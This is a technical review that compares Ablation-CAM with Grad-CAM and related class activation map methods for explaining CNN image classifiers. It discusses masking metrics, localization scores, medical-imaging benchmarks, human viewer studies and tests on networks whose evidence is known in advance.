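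Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ can produce different heatmaps on networks like ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, because feature maps with negative learned weights darken the Grad-CAM heatmap but not the Grad-CAM++ heatmap. Desai and Ramaswamy left Grad-CAM++ out of their tests on these two networks because they mistakenly considered the methods equivalent on such networks.

Two later studies support the explanation by size. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) each propose a new method and compare it with older ones. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, both studies found that Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM but slightly worse insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on pixel order. But Poppi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ scored better on insertion and deletion too, as did Sahar and colleagues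 on another network, DenseNet-121.

### Independent tests on VGG-16

Jung and Oh ran soft-mask tests on 1,000 random images from each of three datasets, using a VGG-16 network trained on each dataset. Their paper proposes LIFT-CAM, so they had no stake in Ablation-CAM performing well. Lower values are better in the average drop columns, and higher values are better in the columns for average drop in deletion. All values are percentages.

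| Method | Average drop: ImageNet | VOC | COCO | Drop in deletion: ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 | 30.60 | 17.43 | 25.66 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 17.20 | 20.87 | 27.98 | 15.85 | 24.16 |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.36 | 30.04 | 29.92 | 30.48 | 17.09 | 24.95 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 17.49 | 23.66 | 27.52 | 14.12 | 17.35 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 | 23.99 | 32.52 | 19.42 | 26.75 |
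| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 | 32.95 | 20.09 | 26.34 |

Ablation-CAM beats Grad-CAM in every column. On average drop, it does clearly worse than Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on VOC (25.49% against 17.20% and 17.49%) and slightly worse than both on COCO. But when the test removes the highlighted region, Ablation-CAM beats both on all three datasets and has the best score of any method on COCO.

Jung and Oh note that all three of their soft-mask measures, including the rate of increase, favour heatmaps of large magnitude. That can explain Grad-CAM++'s low average drop on VOC, but not why Ablation-CAM scores best on deletion, where a brighter heatmap also removes more of the image. The deletion columns are therefore better evidence of how well the heatmaps locate the parts of the image the network used.

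Another result in the same paper also suggests this. Jung and Oh computed weights from a single random order of the feature maps, which gives a very noisy estimate of the Shapley values. On VOC these weights had an average drop of 22.93%, lower than Ablation-CAM's 25.49%, even though Ablation-CAM's weights are closer to the Shapley values. The noisy weights did worse on deletion, at 17.35% against Ablation-CAM's 19.42%. Perhaps the noise spreads the heatmap over more of the picture. With 100 random orders, the average drop fell to 16.71% and the drop in deletion rose to 20.64%, so better estimates improved both measures.

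The insertion and deletion areas remove the influence of brightness. Jung and Oh computed them on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing 2.5% of the pixels at a time:

| Method, best first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.0866 | 0.4712 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0873 | 0.4685 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.0883 | 0.4457 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0891 | 0.4427 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0969 | 0.4350 |
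| Score-CAM | 0.1002 | 0.4345 |

Ablation-CAM's insertion area is about 6% larger than Grad-CAM's, and its deletion area is 2% smaller. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which did well on average drop, come last on both measures. As in the 2020 experiment, when every method shows the same number of pixels, Ablation-CAM beats Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ falls behind.

Results from a thousand images can vary by chance. In their *Supplementary Material*, Jung and Oh repeated the ImageNet tests on ten random samples. Grad-CAM's average drop ranged from 29.23% to 34.43% between samples, a wider range than most gaps between methods. But every method explained the same images in each sample, and Ablation-CAM had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM in all ten, with a mean of 28.17% against 32.07%. LIFT-CAM beat Ablation-CAM in all ten, but by only 0.23 points on average, and Score-CAM beat it in three. XGrad-CAM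 had a higher rate of increase than Ablation-CAM in the main paper's sample, 25.0% against 24.1%, but over the ten samples Ablation-CAM's rate was higher, at 25.97% against 25.44%.

The choice of layer matters about as much as the choice between the leading methods. When Jung and Oh moved LIFT-CAM one convolutional layer back in VGG-16, its average drop on ImageNet rose from 29.15% to 30.17%, which is worse than the results for Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM at the last layer.

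Fu and colleagues ran a removal test on the ImageNet validation set, also with VGG-16. They blended the top 20% of pixels into the average colour, in proportion to the heatmap's value at each pixel, and measured the fraction of confidence lost. Grad-CAM++ did best with 0.494, followed by XGrad-CAM with 0.491, Ablation-CAM with 0.484 and Grad-CAM with 0.469. They used their modified version of Ablation-CAM, so the result doesn't quite test the published formula. The comparison is also uneven despite the fixed 20%, because a heatmap that is brighter within its top 20% erases more of the image.

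### ResNet-50, and two methods that should tie

Jung and Oh also tested ResNet-50 with soft masks. Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM share a row in their table because the network's linear head makes the two methods' weights proportional. On ImageNet, these two methods had an average drop of 13.21%, compared with 13.36% for XGrad-CAM, 14.81% for Score-CAM, 15.80% for Grad-CAM and 16.35% for Grad-CAM++. On VOC, Score-CAM did better than both, with an average drop of 9.79% compared with their 10.34%.

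The 15.80% for Grad-CAM and the 13.36% for XGrad-CAM should be equal, because XGrad-CAM reduces to Grad-CAM on a network with this kind of head. Poppi and colleagues leave XGrad-CAM out of their ResNet tests for this reason.

The 2026 studies also report different figures for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, but which method has the higher figure varies. Dekdegue and colleagues report 26.32% for Grad-CAM and 22.53% for XGrad-CAM on ResNet-50, while Sahar and colleagues report 54.1% and 64.9%. Taking gradients of the confidence instead of the class score would not make the two methods differ, since the derivatives would still be equal within each map.

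Taking the maps from an earlier point could explain the gap. In ResNet-50, the last convolution is followed by a normalization step, an addition and a ReLU. If the software takes the maps directly after that convolution, the ReLU sets the derivative to zero in some cells and the two means differ. But then the head would no longer be linear, and Jung and Oh would have had no grounds for putting Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM in one row. None of the three papers discusses the gap, and it remains unexplained.

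The unexplained gap of 2.44 points between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM matters for Ablation-CAM because it is almost as large as Ablation-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM in the same table, 2.59 points. Ablation-CAM leads XGrad-CAM, which should produce the same heatmap as Grad-CAM, by only 0.15 points. The 2020 experiment found a difference of 0.69 points in confidence on ResNet-50. The safest reading is that Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM nearly tie on this kind of network.

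### Pictures with two classes

Most ImageNet photographs show one kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights every object, whatever its class, can do well on all the tests above. To check for this, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on VOC 2007 and chose 100 images that contain exactly two classes. For each class in an image, they made a picture with the guided version of each method, which adds pixel-level detail. Five people then said which class each picture highlighted. They could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong.

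The share of correct answers was about 0.709 for Grad-CAM, 0.702 for XGrad-CAM, 0.700 for Ablation-CAM and 0.308 for Grad-CAM++. The first three are effectively equal. If all five people saw every picture, each method received 1,000 answers, and Grad-CAM had only nine more correct than Ablation-CAM. So Ablation-CAM's small advantage in masking tests did not make its pictures easier to tell apart by class.

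Grad-CAM++ did by far the worst here, although it had the best confidence drop in the same paper. It probably highlights both objects because it ignores the maps that count against the class, which would darken the other object. This problem can't show up in an experiment on single-object images.

### A heatmap that passes without explaining anything

Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, to expose the weakness of average drop. Its heatmap is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0, so multiplying an image by it changes only that pixel. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method they tested.

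Fake-CAM's rate of increase was 45.51%, also better than any real method's. Changing one corner pixel raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, and any rise, however small, counts as a success. Fake-CAM does score poorly on deletion, where a smaller area is better. Its area on VGG-16 was 32.87 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 8.82 for Grad-CAM++.

Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities. The first is coherency, the correlation between the original heatmap and a second one computed from the masked image. The second is one minus the complexity, which penalizes heatmaps that cover the whole image. The third is one minus the average drop. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency but the maximum complexity, so its ADCC is close to zero. On VGG-16, Score-CAM scored 81.66, Grad-CAM++ 75.65 and Grad-CAM 53.52. Poppi and colleagues did not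 test Ablation-CAM.

ADCC can also give a high score to a method that doesn't use the network. Suppose a method returns the same bright spot in the middle for every picture. The second heatmap always equals the first, so coherency is perfect. With a complexity of 20% and an average drop of 40%, which is conceivable because photographers tend to centre their subject, the ADCC would be 76.6, higher than Grad-CAM's.

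### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent masking comparisons do not settle whether Ablation-CAM's advantage holds, because several of them leave it out. Dekdegue and colleagues compare seven methods on ImageNet, VOC and four collections of plant photographs without it in their main results, and Sahar and colleagues omit it from their tests on ImageNet and on a dataset of flowers. They do show how far a ranking from one paper carries over to the next. The table gives the average drop, in percent, that four papers report for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

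| Method | Jung and Oh | Poppi and colleagues | Dekdegue and colleagues | Sahar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.8 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 54.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 16.4 | 12.8 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 13.4 | not tested | 22.5 | 64.9 |
| Score-CAM | 14.8 | 8.6 | 20.1 | 48.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 13.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Grad-CAM's average drop varies from 15.8% to 54.1% across papers that nominally use the same method, network and dataset. Grad-CAM++ is the worst of the methods in the first column and the best in the last. Sampling error is too small to explain these differences, since Sahar and colleagues used 500 images and report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points for these four methods. One difference between the papers is that Dekdegue and colleagues measure confidence in the correct class, while Sahar and colleagues measure confidence in the predicted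 class. The trained weights and the exact layer may also differ.

The same problem occurs with VGG-16. Grad-CAM's average drop is 31.89% in Jung and Oh's main test but 66.42% in Poppi and colleagues' study. In the second study, Grad-CAM's insertion area was 19.56, while Fake-CAM reached 35.70 even though it gives almost every pixel the same value and so doesn't rank them meaningfully. Grad-CAM's ranking is unlikely to be worse than a meaningless one, so something in that set-up probably put it at a disadvantage.

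The ranking of methods also depends on the images used. Dekdegue and colleagues found an average drop of 7.70% for Score-CAM and 26.42% for Grad-CAM on PlantVillage, a collection of photographs of diseased leaves. On Plant Leaves, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 15.70% against 16.80% for Score-CAM. Measures with the same name can also follow different procedures. For example, *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) uses modified versions of insertion and deletion.

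Medical researchers still use Ablation-CAM. *StoneXAI-Net*, a 2026 system that finds kidney stones in CT scans, merges heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM into approximate labels. Merging the maps doesn't show how they rank. The system divides by the class score plus a small constant. This prevents division by zero, but a negative class score still reverses the heatmap.

### Unfamiliar images and random masks

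As with occlusion, the confidence may fall because the mask removes evidence for the class or because the masked image differs from the images the network was trained on. The masks are also much larger than a typical occluding square, and the 2020 experiment blanked up to 80% of the pixels.

A random mask of the same size helps separate these causes. If a heatmap marks the pixels that support the class, removing its highest-ranked pixels should lower the class score more than removing random ones. *endoExplain* (2026) includes this control in an audit of a classifier for colonoscopy images. It tests five methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM, which uses the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class.

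On the 172 images with high scores, removing the regions highlighted by each of the five methods lowered the class score by an average of 0.518 to 1.687 points, depending on the method. Random deletion lowered it more, by 1.906 points. On the full set of 1,000 images, random deletion lowered the score by 0.562 and HiResCAM by 0.321, while the score rose on average with the other four methods. Random deletion may lower the score more because it disturbs the whole picture, while a heatmap confines the damage to one region.

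In that audit, Eigen-CAM's heatmaps overlapped most with the actual lesions, but deleting the regions they highlighted raised the class score by 0.192 points on average. A heatmap that covers the right object can therefore still fail a masking test.

Neither Jung and Oh nor Fu and colleagues report results for a random mask, so their numbers don't show how much better than chance Ablation-CAM or Grad-CAM is. Their results do support a comparison between methods, because the masked images contain the same kind of unfamiliar blanks whichever method is used. In that comparison, Ablation-CAM is consistently a little better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

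## Agreement with object boxes and with human viewers

Masking experiments test which pixels the network needs. Researchers also check whether heatmaps match where people see the object. They either compare the heatmaps with boxes drawn by annotators or show them to people. On VGG-16, Ablation-CAM puts slightly more of its heatmap inside the box than Grad-CAM does, and viewers in the 2020 paper preferred it. Both results are better evidence that its heatmaps look right to people than that they are faithful to the network.

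### The energy-based pointing game

In the original pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object. Jung and Oh use a later version, introduced with Score-CAM, that counts every pixel. If $H_{ij}$ is the value of the enlarged heatmap at pixel $(i,j)$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} H_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} H_{ij}}$$

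Suppose an image has four equal parts with heatmap values of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the box covers the first two. The heatmap's total "energy" is 2, of which 1.6 is in the box, so the score is 80%. The measure penalizes brightness outside the box but not gaps inside it, so a heatmap that is bright only in the first part would score 100% even though it leaves half the object dark.

Jung and Oh calculated this score for VGG-16 on ten random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images:

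| Method | Mean share inside the box | Lowest and highest sample |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 53.68% | 51.32%, 55.82% |
| Ablation-CAM | 53.15% | 50.77%, 55.28% |
| Score-CAM | 52.15% | 50.23%, 54.35% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.36% | 48.41%, 52.48% |
| Grad-CAM | 49.08% | 46.71%, 51.01% |
| XGrad-CAM | 48.99% | 46.65%, 50.94% |

Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM in all ten samples, so chance in drawing the images does not explain its four-point lead. The ten values listed for Ablation-CAM average 52.95%, not the published 53.15%. The first sample's value, 52.92%, is probably a misprint for 54.92%, which would give the published mean and match the pattern in the other nine samples. With either value, the lead over Grad-CAM is about four points.

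It is harder to say whether 53% is good, because the table doesn't include a baseline. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score the share of the image that the box covers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by dividing the proportion by the box's share of the image and calls the result lift. A uniform heatmap has a lift of 1.

Grad-CAM's median share inside the target was 71.2% on VOC photographs but 3.4% on brain scans with tumours. The lifts were much closer, at 1.53 for the photographs and 1.65 for the scans, because the VOC boxes cover 44% of the image on average and the tumours only a few percent. If the ImageNet boxes covered 40% of the image, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results in the table above would correspond to lifts of about 1.33 for Ablation-CAM and 1.23 for Grad-CAM.

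A uniform heatmap is a weak baseline if photographers centre their subjects. *endoExplain*, which audits colonoscopy classifiers, also scores random heatmaps and a fixed blob in the middle of the frame. The same check on ImageNet would show how much of the 53% comes from the usual position of objects.

Fu and colleagues also report a test of "localization capability", but it uses no boxes. It is their masking test, described earlier.

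### Medical images

Two recent medical studies that include Ablation-CAM reach opposite results. Both apply a threshold to turn the heatmap into a highlighted region, then measure how much it overlaps the annotated region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Unlike the pointing game score, IoU falls when the highlighted region misses part of the object.

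Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification*, compared nine methods on head CT scans in which experts had outlined the bleeding. The network, EfficientNetV2-S, was trained only to detect whether a slice showed bleeding. Ablation-CAM had the best pixel overlap, with an IoU of about 0.40. HiResCAM did best when they compared boxes around the highlighted regions with boxes around the bleeding. The two rankings can differ because a thin spur on a region can greatly enlarge its box while adding few pixels.

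The best overlap, 0.40, came from the network's fifth stage. In the usual numbering, more nonlinear layers follow that stage, so ablation weights and gradient weights can differ substantially there. But nine methods were compared at several stages, and the highest of so many results tends to be a slight overestimate.

In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. The network was a DenseNet-121, which ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the box, and recall is the share of the box that the heatmap highlights.

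| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.181 | 0.251 | 0.568 |
| LayerCAM | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.567 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| Score-CAM | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.049 | 0.081 | 0.161 |

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM nearly tie, as they did in masking tests on networks with this kind of head. Both do badly, with more than 90% of the area they highlight falling outside the radiologists' boxes.

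The winning method, Khadka and colleagues' own, also uses score drops as weights. It first searches for a small set of feature maps that preserves the prediction but would no longer do so if any map were removed, then adds up only those maps. With a linear head, a map's score drop does not depend on the other maps, so the selected maps have the same relative weights as in Ablation-CAM. The gain must therefore come mainly from leaving maps out or from how the method rescales the finished sum. On these X-rays, which maps were included seems to have mattered far more than whether the weights came from ablation or gradients.

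Changing the weights can't help much if the object is smaller than a cell of the feature map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues calculate that pituitary tumours cover an average of 0.9 of a cell in the last layer of their network. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM++ map fell inside such a tumour in only 0.7% of cases. They did not test Ablation-CAM, but it would use the same coarse feature maps.

### The three viewer studies of 2020

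Desai and Ramaswamy ran three studies with people. In the preference study, ten people with no knowledge of deep learning compared Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps for 250 images. Ablation-CAM received 130.8 points, Grad-CAM 62.8, and the answer "same" 56.4. The points total 250, which suggests that each image was worth one point, split according to the ten answers. If so, Ablation-CAM won about 52% of all judgements and 68% of those that expressed a preference.

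That is a clear majority, but the paper gives no confidence interval for it. If each person judged every image, there were 2,500 judgements. Treating them as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is, because they came from only ten people, and someone who likes large, smooth heatmaps will probably prefer them in image after image. A safer analysis would treat each person as one observation. The totals are compatible with either eight or nine of the ten people favouring Ablation-CAM overall. A two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.11 for eight and 0.02 for nine.

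The images came from the five ImageNet classes on which VGG-16 performed best. This leaves out the difficult classes and most of the mistakes, where people have the most reason to look at a heatmap. Both methods explained the same images, so the choice does not automatically favour Ablation-CAM. But if saturation is what harms Grad-CAM, its disadvantage may be largest on classes that the network recognizes easily.

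The second study compared networks instead of methods. Viewers saw Ablation-CAM explanations for VGG-16 and AlexNet and judged which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 is more accurate, so useful explanations should let people pick it out. Its average score was 1.31, where 1 means slightly more reliable and 2 means clearly more reliable. That is closer to "slightly", though Desai and Ramaswamy read it as "clearly". The average also doesn't show how much the answers varied. If 0 stood for no difference, the same score could mean that about two thirds of the answers were "clearly" and the rest were "no difference".

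This design has an advantage over asking viewers for a preference, because a method that drew the same attractive outline for every network would fail. It still does not isolate the effect of the ablation weights, since VGG-16 and AlexNet have different feature maps and their heatmaps would differ even if every map had the same weight. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier obtained a score of 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM in a similar comparison of these two networks. The two studies used different viewers and images, so the gap of 0.04 between their scores is no evidence that either method is better.

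In the class-identification study, viewers named the class highlighted in pictures made with Guided Ablation-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. Over 50 image-category pairs, they were right 73.6% of the time with Guided Ablation-CAM and 65.4% with Guided Grad-CAM. These percentages would be consistent with ten viewers each judging all 50 pairs, with 368 and 327 correct answers out of 500.

On that assumption, the uncertainty depends on how much the viewers agreed. If all 500 answers were independent, the 95% interval around the 8.2-point difference would be about 6 points either way. If the ten viewers always gave the same answer to the same picture, each method would have only 50 independent results, and the interval would be about 18 points either way. Both calculations treat the two methods as separate samples, and a pair-by-pair comparison could be more precise. The advantage may be real, but 50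 pairs are too few to be confident of it.

The closest thing to a replication, the two-class study by Fu and colleagues described earlier, found almost no difference between Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Fu and colleagues used their own modified version of Ablation-CAM, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. A larger study could follow the design in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), which recruited 200 people from 21 countries. Each participant viewed heatmaps for 31 images, each containing at least two objects, and chose the class the model seemed to focus on. The study included one especially easy heatmap as an attention check and excluded anyone who got it wrong from the analysis.

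### Plausible heatmaps and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it matches what a person would point to, and faithful if it matches what the network used. Suppose a network recognizes a boxer dog entirely by its face. One heatmap covers only the face and another covers the whole dog. Most viewers would probably prefer the second, which would also have the higher IoU. Both would score 100% in the pointing game. Only the first is faithful, because the body made no difference to the class score.

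Ablation-CAM could benefit from this preference. As shown earlier, activation counts twice in its heatmaps, so a map that is active over a large area can make the heatmap broader than the class score justifies. If the extra area falls on the object, viewers may like the heatmap for a reason unrelated to what the network used. The preference study cannot rule this out, because the viewers could not know which parts of the dog VGG-16 used.

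A heatmap can also score poorly on localization even when it correctly shows what the network used. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had a lift of 3.01 for meningiomas but only 1.30 for gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour cover similar areas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. The network may use that swelling, which lies outside the annotated tumour, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower for highlighting it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

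On the brain scans, LayerCAM put its brightest point inside the tumour 30.7% of the time, more often than any other existing method they tested and well above Grad-CAM's 19.9%. But its heatmaps changed little when they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones. Such a heatmap can show where the tumour is, but it explains little about why the classifier gave its answer.

The method that overlaps most with object outlines can also be far from the best on insertion and deletion. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that Score-CAM overlapped most with the animals' outlines in photographs of birds and pets. But on the bird photographs, Score-CAM trailed the paper's own method by at least 13 percentage points on insertion and 24 on deletion.

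### Whether heatmaps help people predict or debug a model

Many viewer studies still measure whether people like an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Trust alone is a poor target, because a heatmap that makes people trust a wrong classification does harm.

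Other studies give viewers a task with a correct answer. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), people saw a heatmap and an image masked with it, and had to name the object. They then saw the original image with all four competing heatmaps side by side. This order separates recognition from preference, but the naming task still tests whether a person can recognize the object from the visible region. A network may recognize it from a patch of texture that means nothing to a person.

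In a more direct test of understanding, people would study a model's heatmaps and then predict its outputs for new images. None of the three 2020 studies included such a test, so they do not show whether Ablation-CAM helps people predict what a network will do.

Debugging can even require a heatmap that looks wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example in which a network learned to rely on a marker added to its training images. Its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the marker in every marked image, and in 92% of the clean images it fell where the marker would have been. These heatmaps reveal the fault, but someone asked to choose the better-looking heatmap would probably reject one that highlights an empty patch, and it would count as a miss if scored against a box around the object.

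## Tests on networks whose evidence is known in advance

An annotator's box marks the object, but the network may have used something else, so researchers can build a network in which part of the image has no connection to the class score. Any brightness in that part of a heatmap is an error. On networks like this, Ablation-CAM makes much the same errors as Grad-CAM, because both give each feature map a single weight.

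### A classifier cut off from the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer passes 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells to the first fully connected layer without the final pooling step. In that fully connected layer, they set every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of the maps to zero and kept it there throughout training, so the fully connected layers can use only the top five rows.

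The part of the image that cannot affect the output is smaller than nine fourteenths, because each cell depends on a patch much larger than itself. At this depth in VGG-16, the patch is 196 pixels high. The fifth row of cells is centred near pixel row 72, so its patches reach down to about row 170. Only the 54 pixel rows below that, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

After training on ImageNet, the masked network had the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5% without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle. The masked network is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary classifier.

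The two test sets, STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN, each contain one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image shows two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the unseen part. Each STACK-MIX image joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves an obvious seam, so the STACK-GEN images were made with the image generator DALL·E 3, which drew one animal stacked on top of another. They were then cropped so that the lower animal lay mostly in the unseen part.

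If $\Lambda$ is the enlarged heatmap and $\Lambda_{\text{unseen}}$ its bottom 54 rows, the measure is

$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{unseen}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where the norm is again Euclidean. A perfect heatmap scores 0. A uniform one scores about 49, the square root of 24% times 100. These are the means and spreads for each method's heatmaps of the predicted class:

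| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the masked image the highest class score. Eigen-CAM, which does not use the class, does no better than a uniform heatmap.

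Because the measure uses norms, a score of 21 means that the unseen region holds 0.21², or about 4%, of the heatmap's squared brightness, not 21% of its brightness. The error is modest on average but large enough to show up as a highlighted patch on an animal that had no influence on the prediction.

Ablation-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM is too small to rely on. The two methods differ by 1.7 points on STACK-MIX and 0.8 on STACK-GEN. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 100 images, each mean on STACK-MIX is uncertain by a little over one point. Both methods were tested on the same images, so an image-by-image comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

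### Why an accurate weight does not help

As in the earlier example of the car and the bicycle, suppose that a feature map has two cells and the head ignores one of them. This time the ignored cell is the more active one, with an activation of 5 at the bottom against 2 at the top. The class score is 4 plus three times the top activation, which gives 10. Ablating the map lowers the score to 4, so its Ablation-CAM weight is 0.6, the fraction of the score that the map contributes. The score's derivative is 3 for the top cell and 0 for the bottom cell, so the Grad-CAM weight is their average, 1.5.

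| | Top cell | Bottom cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 5 |
| Points contributed to the class score | 6 | 0 |
| Ablation-CAM heatmap | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 0 |

The two class activation maps are identical after rescaling, and both are brightest in the cell that the head ignores. Any other positive weight would give the same rescaled map, because it multiplies both cells and leaves their ratio at 2 to 5, so measuring the weight more accurately can't correct the location.

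With many maps, the errors can partly cancel. A map that is active only in the bottom rows has a score drop of zero, so Ablation-CAM gives it no weight. Maps with negative weights can also darken an ignored cell that other maps brighten. The errors come mostly from maps that are active in both parts of the image, which two animals of the same class are likely to produce. Scores on ordinary photographs could be lower.

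The measure also misses some misplaced brightness. The head ignores nine rows of cells, but the unseen region covers only about the lowest three and a half. Brightness in the rest of the ignored rows does not count as an error, because pixels there can still affect the head's input through cells higher up.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM can make this mistake even before training. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer that ignores the lower half of the pooled maps. The filters and the remaining linear weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. With $V$ filters, where $V$ is more than 20, the expected heatmap value at any cell is at least

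$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

The feature maps have $h$ by $w$ cells before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it, and $m$ is the patch of the image under the cell. The bound is positive wherever that patch isn't completely black, including in the lower half.

The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM explains much of this result. The linear weights are symmetric around zero, so before the ReLU a cell's value is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The same argument applies to raw score drops. Nothing in these methods therefore keeps ignored cells dark, but an experiment was needed to find out how bright they are in a trained network.

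### Four images with separate heads

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same failure with a different construction in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each one separately through the convolutional layers, and gave each its own head, so the score for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They call the test DiFull because it fully disconnects the photographs.

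The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, so a method that merely finds features of the class will highlight both. Rao and colleagues score each heatmap by the share of its positive values that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect heatmap scores 1, a uniform one scores 0.25, and one that highlights only the two matching photographs, and equally, scores 0.5.

Rao and colleagues produced 2,000 heatmaps per method with VGG-19 and ResNet-152. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all tended to highlight both photographs of the class. They attribute this to the methods giving each feature map a single weight. LayerCAM, which weights each cell by its own positive gradient, highlighted only the photograph connected to the class score. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the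 score.

ResNet-152 normally gives every cell of a final feature map equal influence, which prevents this error. In DiFull, the head for the top left photograph averages only that photograph's cells, so the map's other cells have no influence on that head and the error can occur. The ResNet-152 result therefore shows the effect of using only part of a map, and is only weak evidence about heatmaps for the unmodified network.

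Rao and colleagues call DiFull a necessary test. Passing it isn't sufficient, because it doesn't measure whether the highlighted areas within the correct photograph are in the right place. Plain input gradients pass almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. But when all four photographs shared one network and one score per class, they were nearly as likely to highlight the wrong photographs as the right one.

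### HiResCAM: a separate weight for every cell

HiResCAM avoids the error by dropping the average over each map. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own derivative and then add up the maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

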